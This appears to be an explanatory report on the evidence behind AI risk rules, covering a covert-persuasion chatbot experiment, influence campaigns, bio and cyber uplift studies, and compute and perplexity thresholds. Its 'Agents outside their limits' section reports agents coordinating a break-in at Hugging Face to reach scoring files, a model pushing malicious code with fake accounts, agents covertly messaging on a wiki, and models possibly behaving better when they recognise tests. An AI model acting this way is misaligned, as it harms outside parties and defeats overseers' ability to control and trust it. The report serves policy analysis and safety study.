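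- For the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The second group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third also had an ordinary chatbot, followed at the end by one conversation that openly argued against the user's view of basic income.

The researchers picked this topic to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into everyday talk about jobs and money.

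Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The team converted these effects into votes by treating support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. On that measure, the hidden argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

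The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The result in standard deviations is firmer but still borderline. It was significant in a one-sided test, which tests only for an effect in the expected direction (p = 0.025), but would be right at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The open conversation's effect is clear, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9 points.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which brought the figure to 60% by the end.

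But low exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people actually reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the weaker effect on those reached accounts for a factor of about five. A passing remark in a chat about something else is a weak form of persuasion. Sentences naming basic income totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but did not change their minds more.

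The difference in timing also makes "1 against 21" look more dramatic than it is. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but someone might have heard the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the average effect was 0.099, three times the overall figure. The team warns against treating this as proof, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group. In a side experiment on the same service, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later.

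### From one conversation to an electorate

These two studies agree on what a chatbot can do to someone who is paying attention. They differ because persuasion also requires an audience, which the first study supplied and the second had to find. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. How long the effect lasts has to be added:

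shift in the electorate = share of voters reached × shift among those reached × share of the shift that lasts until the vote

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into an open conversation as effective as the one about basic income. If they vote the next day, the result moves by about 0.4 points (0.02 × 21). If they vote ten months later and only a seventh of the effect remains, as in the British follow-up, it moves by 0.06 points (0.02 × 21 / 7). Both figures are on the high side, because people hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income. Even so, 0.4 points could decide a very close election, and a campaign that reached ten times as many voters would matter in many more.

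Few people seem to start conversations with chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot, Claude, from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. That is still 10,000 in every 100 million conversations, but the people having them are a small part of any electorate, and those who bring up politics are often the hardest to persuade.

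Velez and colleagues also argue that hidden persuasion would drive away a company's customers. People in the hidden-argument group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it noticeably less during the study, so this loss of customers is still a prediction based on what people said.

The fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics with a hidden instruction looks overstated, at least for a restrained effort over two months. But a company could go further than the researchers did by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it, steering users on many issues at once, or choosing slanted sources. Those methods are untested, as is the effect of relying on one chatbot for years.

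### How influence campaigns use AI

The best public evidence of how people use these systems to try to manipulate opinion comes from the AI companies that catch them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel.

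OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write posts under the names of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants, write code to automate logins, and polish its staff's work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes how such groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

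In these cases AI mainly made propaganda cheaper to produce. Propagandists have long used invented personas and supposed communities of experts to gain credibility, and the operators still had to find an audience, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict. These uses are very different from the long one-to-one arguments that worked so well in experiments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

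OpenAI can see only what happens on its own services and reports only the operations it catches. A careful group running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers would not appear in these reports. The claim that AI is already giving covert campaigns mass influence is unsupported, but the evidence is too incomplete to disprove it.

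## What evidence supports the catastrophic-risk claims behind AI rules?

The EU's 2025 code of practice asks makers of the most capable AI models to assess four risks: manipulation, help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. The evidence for the last three varies widely. Criminals already use AI to attack computer networks, though mostly by exploiting familiar weaknesses. The evidence on biological weapons comes only from tests, and the best laboratory trial was too small to be conclusive. In 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of the limits set for them and attacked real targets, but the claim that such behavior could lead to catastrophe still rests on arguments about future systems.

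The measures that decide which models the rules cover are less well supported than the risk claims. The main one, the amount of computation used in training, no longer tracks capability well.

### What the laws assume

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusually precise. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

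- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU AI Act requires makers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Its recitals mention weapons, cyberattacks and problems controlling the models. Neither law bans a model for being too capable.

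| Claim | Observed harm | Controlled tests | What still depends on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lets people without expertise make biological weapons | No known attack | Large gains on computer-based tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory | Better models will close the gap between the two |
| AI carries out catastrophic cyberattacks | A rise in ordinary attacks that use AI | Two models solved Britain's hardest hacking test | One attack could reach catastrophic scale |
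| AI systems escape human control | Agents broke into a real company's systems | Several models attacked in replays of a British incident | Future agents could resist being stopped and cause lasting harm |

### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

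Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This null result is inconclusive because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial could not rule out AI raising a beginner's chance of success from 6.6% to about 17%, or cutting it to under 2%. With a success rate this low, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

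Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference that just missed statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which was not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

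AI's benefit is much clearer for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

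These results fit together if the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from written advice. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. But part of the obstacle may be temporary. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the best out of the models. In lessons from the laboratory trial published by METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial notes that 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault.

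The laboratory result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk. That suggests experts had put too much weight on written tests. The result is less informative about the models of December 2026, which are far stronger. Companies launched four leading models while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR's post proposes two such trials a year. This one cost $1.9 million, so the author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger barrier than money.

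The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might worry a government most. They already have the hands-on skills, so AI's ability to plan and troubleshoot could matter more to them. In its post, METR calls for studies of expert teams and warns that they will be much harder to run. The computer-based results are good evidence that models can provide the "expert-level assistance" that SB 53 refers to, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could use it to make a weapon.

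### Cyberattacks

The cyber claim has the best evidence of actual harm, and part of it began as a forecast. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found.

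Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two November statements are hard to reconcile, though victims may have taken weeks to report the attacks, or the first statement may have concerned only newly discovered flaws. The warning still proved more accurate than the forecast that AI would radically disrupt the 2024 elections, because a rise did follow within months. The announcement gave no count, so it is impossible to judge from it how large the rise was.

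The NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This matches an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without up-to-date security fixes.

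There is strong evidence that AI makes ordinary attacks more common, but not that it has produced an attack on the scale SB 53 describes. The law's definition also leaves out a more likely kind of damage, the combined harm from many smaller attacks. A thousand attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of harm, though none would come near the law's threshold.

Test results give more reason to expect worse. On 1 December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), this was because two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. This is good evidence of capability, but the test used an artificial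 network, so it cannot show how defenders would respond to a real attack or how much damage would follow.

A rule can fail to reduce a risk even when the evidence for that risk is strong. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the recent attacks largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Requiring leading developers to publish safety plans does little to stop a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer, though it could do more to prevent misuse of the strongest models.

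### Agents outside their limits

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot regain control. This becomes a catastrophe only if the systems exceed their limits, withstand attempts to stop them, and cause severe harm. The incidents of 2026 provide strong evidence for the first condition, some for the second, and very little for the third.

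The largest incident was in July, during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The investigators, two METR staff members and a contractor for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached the files they were after, and seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

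Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others. Instead, hundreds of agents with separate tasks had formed teams (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator, concluded that nobody has good methods for understanding or overseeing large groups of agents, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

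Most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found the message board, so the 700 agents were a small part of the total. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, so joining in was normal once agents could coordinate. Tests on one agent at a time could easily miss this behavior.

The second incident involved fewer agents but produced better evidence about causes. During a hacking exercise in July, some of the models AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

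Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) gives AISI's total for all models as ten runs out of 122. If both counts cover the same exercise, the other models did this in only one of 79 runs. The rate for Mythos 5, about one in five, doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

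One innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 treated everything as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a safe copy. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The explanation is therefore incomplete at best. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5's were the most extreme.

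Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising tests. The second possibility is more troubling because good test results would then be weak evidence of how the models behave outside tests. It is very hard to rule out with more tests of the same kind.

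Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling the agents in these events "rogue" treats software as if it were a person and hides other important issues. That is a reasonable complaint about the headlines, but the risk claim concerns what agents do, and a break-in harms its victim whether or not the software had anything like an intention. Moody also describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before the public did. SB 53 would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report it, because the law's definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

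Neither incident shows that people were unable to stop the agents. The attack on Hugging Face had mostly ended by the time the agents lost their access, and neither incident caused anything like 50 deaths. The idea that more capable agents would resist control for longer and do far more damage is an extrapolation, though it has become a more reasonable one. The economist Joshua Gans, a sceptic, had argued for waiting until there was evidence of serious harm, but after reading METR's report he wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that the moment to act had come.

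### Where experts agree

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is the broadest attempt to summarise expert opinion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Its contributors broadly agreed that AI was improving quickly but unevenly, and that criminals and state-backed groups were already using it in cyber operations. They also agreed that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release. On biological weapons, they noted that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help beginners. The laboratory trial, which came out two weeks later, did not remove this uncertainty.

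The experts disagreed most about loss of control. Some found the scenarios implausible, while others thought them likely enough to need attention now, given how severe they would be. Overall, the report concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but showed early signs of some of them. The July incidents are more serious than the laboratory examples available then, so this part of the report needs revision most. The experts were also unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. By September the NCSC's Dave Chismon expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

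### Thresholds based on computation

A law on dangerous models has to specify which models it covers. Both the EU and California chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. For the first stage of training, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk, and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

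Legislators had good reasons to use a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can roughly check it, and a high threshold spares small companies. For years, more compute also reliably produced more capable models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each main GPT model from OpenAI was about 100 times larger than the last, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

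*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed how far this expectation had failed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. Many had used far fewer, according to a post by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

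This matters more for California than for the EU. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10²⁶, so Anthropic probably remains covered through its largest models. But the duty to publish a safety report before release applies only to models above that threshold. A rival that reached the same ability without ever crossing the threshold would not be covered by the law at all. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many models fell below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

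A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in the second and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the third. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would by then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

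backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, draws a wider conclusion. Many proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large groups of computers, and these would fail if developers could train dangerous models on smaller ones that nobody monitors. That may be too pessimistic. Someone replied that Anthropic's claim covers only most of its models, so the very strongest may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a model is also only one use of computers, and running thousands of agents takes a great deal of computing power too.

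Like the DSA's rule on profiling, a compute threshold targets something regulators can easily identify, but the danger comes from what a model can do and whether people can control it.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another yardstick. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the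 loss.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of training rather than the effort. If a company finds a more efficient training method, its models' perplexity falls even though its compute does not rise. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures since GPT-3.5, which gave competitors useful information about its progress.

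Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but raised three objections. First, perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks, which can add a lot of ability without changing its perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss (the measure from which perplexity is calculated) but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

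Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing training so that the score gets worse but the model does not. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. Inspectors could catch a trick that crude, but subtler changes would be harder to tell from ordinary design choices.

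The third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where Kaplan sees a greater danger of teaching models unwanted behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training exercises for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This supports Kaplan's concern about the second stage, but the claim that a limit would push companies towards it is a prediction.

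The first objection is the most damaging to a rule that uses perplexity alone, and the scores make it hard to dispute. It is less damaging to Pachocki's proposal, because he included other measurements and acknowledged progress outside the first stage as a weakness. According to Larsen and colleagues, he also conceded that companies' scores are hard to compare, that perplexity has no direct link to tests of dangerous abilities, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues would support a limit of this kind but prefer other ways of slowing development.

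No experiment has connected a particular perplexity or amount of compute to a beginner's chance of making a weapon or an agent's tendency to exceed its limits, which is a problem for any rule that uses these numbers. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to the loss-of-control claim than perplexity is, but it is harder to measure because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

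## Why did policy and evidence diverge, and do the same causes apply to AI?

Lawmakers began writing rules on feeds years before anyone ran a large experiment on them, and no experiment supports the compute thresholds in AI law either. Most causes of the first gap also apply to AI: terms with shifting meanings, stories that seem too obvious to test, slow research, data that companies withhold, and rewards for confident claims. AI differs in that researchers can test many of a model's abilities before its release, and several AI companies are asking for rules instead of resisting them. But models change faster than feeds did, and some of the feared harms have never happened, so researchers have no past record from which to estimate their probability.

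Policy can also get ahead of the evidence or fall behind it. Politicians who warned of filter bubbles were often more confident than the evidence justified. In Washington in late 2026, the evidence for some AI risks has grown faster than lawmakers' willingness to legislate.

### Terms that change meaning

Thune's bill used "filter bubble" in a different sense from Pariser's, so studies of Pariser's claim had little bearing on the bill, but the shared term made this hard to see.

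AI law has the same problem. The DSA and the EU AI Act both regulate "systemic risk". The DSA uses the phrase for a platform's effects on society, such as harm to civic discourse. The AI Act applies it to models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of compute.

A leaked draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic set off an open dispute over the word "frontier" in October 2026. The draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the response of David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.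 "Frontier" ordinarily refers to the best models at the time, which a fixed threshold doesn't track. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more ordinary companies, and it also misses capable models that were trained efficiently.

Definitions seem to matter less in the argument about catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Across 1,943 conclusions, speakers left 39.7% of the definitions they relied on unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims. Yet their disagreements about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causes. Definitions and values mattered more in the debate over AI companions. One guest accepted another's figures showing that companions reduce loneliness, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner counts as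 the same good, which more data on loneliness can't settle. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the wider debate.

### A story that seems to need no test

Ranking narrows what people see only if they would have seen more variety without it, and Facebook's chronological feed turned out to be about as one-sided as the ranked one. The filter-bubble story left out this comparison, but it seemed to follow from how the software worked, because a feed that learns what people like and shows them more of it would presumably show them less of everything else.

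Forecasters have also inferred AI's effects from its capabilities. Deepfakes became cheap to make, so commentators expected them to disrupt elections, but to do that, a fake has to reach people who don't already agree with it. Models did well on written biology tests, so specialists expected them to help beginners in the laboratory, where hands-on skill seems to have mattered more.

Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and that 76% of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, causal or otherwise. They compare two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of AI, but they disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

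Their arguments also differ in structure. Yampolskiy's is a single chain, so every step has to hold. If such a chain had five steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the conclusion would be 59% likely (0.9⁵). LeCun offers three separate arguments that catastrophic risks are manageable. If each had a 40% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was sound would be 78% (1 − 0.6³). But one of them relies on a forecast that people will have AI assistants clever enough to block manipulation by other AI systems, which is also an appealing story that nobody has been able to test.

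The incidents of July 2026 were a test of sorts for the first step of the loss-of-control story, but not for the later ones.

### Twelve years of waiting

Pariser's book came out in 2011, and the first results from large experiments came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years after the experiments ended. Researchers needed Meta's help to run them.

California's AI law, SB 53, also came before the best evidence, but by months instead of years. It took effect in January 2026, weeks before the laboratory trial on biological weapons came out and six months before agents attacked Hugging Face.

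One reason is that developers can test many of a model's abilities without involving the public. They can find out before release whether a model can break into a practice network, whereas a feed has political effects only when people use it. These tests are an imperfect guide to behaviour after release, though, and testing a claim about what people can do with a model requires a slower and more expensive study of people, like the biology trial.

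### Findings that expire

By the time a study of a feed appears, the company has usually changed the feed. The political scientist Kevin Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, called this a problem of temporal validity. A finding has external validity if it holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Temporal validity is external validity when the other setting is in the future. Anyone who wants to use a finding will be using it in the future, as Munger noted in a later conference abstract, *Temporal Validity*. Munger argued that because online life changes so fast, the decay of findings could be a large source of error.

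The Meta studies show how quickly findings about a feed can go out of date, since Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, which the researchers were studying. A regulator who applies the 2020 results to 2026 feeds has to assume that six years of redesign made no relevant difference.

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (2024) replies that Munger's conclusions may be too pessimistic. Researchers who understand the individual behaviour behind a result have some basis for predicting where else it will hold. In the X experiment, for example, the size and direction of the 2023 shift in opinion may not recur, because they depended on what was popular on X that summer. But the proposed mechanism, in which an algorithm introduces people to accounts they then keep following, could survive many changes to the ranking formula.

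Evidence about AI goes out of date faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at leading AI companies. The beginners in the biology trial used models from mid-2025, which are already far behind the best current models.

If a test finds that an AI model can do something dangerous, later models will usually be able to do it too, but a finding that a model can't may be out of date within months. Behaviour is less predictable because training can improve it, so a worrying result can also go out of date. In replays of AISI's exercise, for example, newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5 did. A regulator reading an old study of AI should therefore give more weight to what the model could do than to what it couldn't,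 and be cautious with any finding about how it tended to behave.

### Companies that hold the data

Facebook decided which researchers could study its feed and what they could test. Nobody outside Meta could have built a working copy of Facebook, with its users and their friendships. Outsiders can study AI more easily because they can pay to use the leading models or download open ones. Velez and colleagues, for example, built their own chatbot service to test hidden persuasion.

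This advantage doesn't extend to the models that companies keep to themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders can't check whether these employees are right, and must also depend on companies to disclose incidents. OpenAI seems to have been slow to disclose that its agents had taken over a wiki.

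The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that reducing uncertainty was perhaps the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now. One way is to place outside evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. This access goes further than anything Meta offered, but as long as it is voluntary, it is still "independence by permission", because the company can usually withdraw it.

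### Rewards for strong claims

People on all sides of the filter-bubble debate gained from overstating what they knew. A hidden threat to democracy makes a better book, fundraising appeal or Senate speech than a small and uncertain effect. Researchers get more attention when they describe an effect as "three years of polarisation" than as 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. Meta gained from the opposite message, and its executive Nick Clegg stressed how little harm the studies had found.

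AI offers similar rewards. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and a backlash followed.

The press also influences which risks people hear about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms in news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. This suggests that how much attention an outlet gives a risk depends partly on its politics. The sample excluded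 paywalled articles, and the pattern doesn't show which outlets were right.

Meta mostly defended its product, but AI companies are on both sides of the debate, and some are on both at once. Gizmodo cites a report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political funds with a pro-AI agenda. Meanwhile, the heads of leading laboratories are asking the government to restrain their companies.

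### Is the alarm "regulatory capture"?

The most detailed request is Amodei's essay of November 2026. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, but wants to slow down. The main proposals, with details from VandeHei and Allen and from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, are:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use.
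- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine these models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually describes a regulator serving the industry it oversees. Sacks means that leading companies use fear to obtain rules their smaller rivals can't afford. He had been accusing Anthropic of this since October 2025. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing in 2026 that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but companies making many small custom models cannot.

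The economics are sound. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one earning $50 million.

Amodei answers that the rules exempt small companies. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote in August that the rules Anthropic supports apply only to cutting-edge models and to companies above a certain revenue or training budget, so they slow the leaders and leave smaller rivals room. The Decoder reports that he defended SB 53 in the same way, saying it would affect only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. At that threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in startups, replies that many such thresholds fail to protect them, sometimes because the thresholds don't keep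 pace with the industry. Sacks's complaint about 10²⁵ operations is an example.

Another reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and alter until few safeguards remain. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's answer, because exempting more small developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves more of this risk unaddressed.

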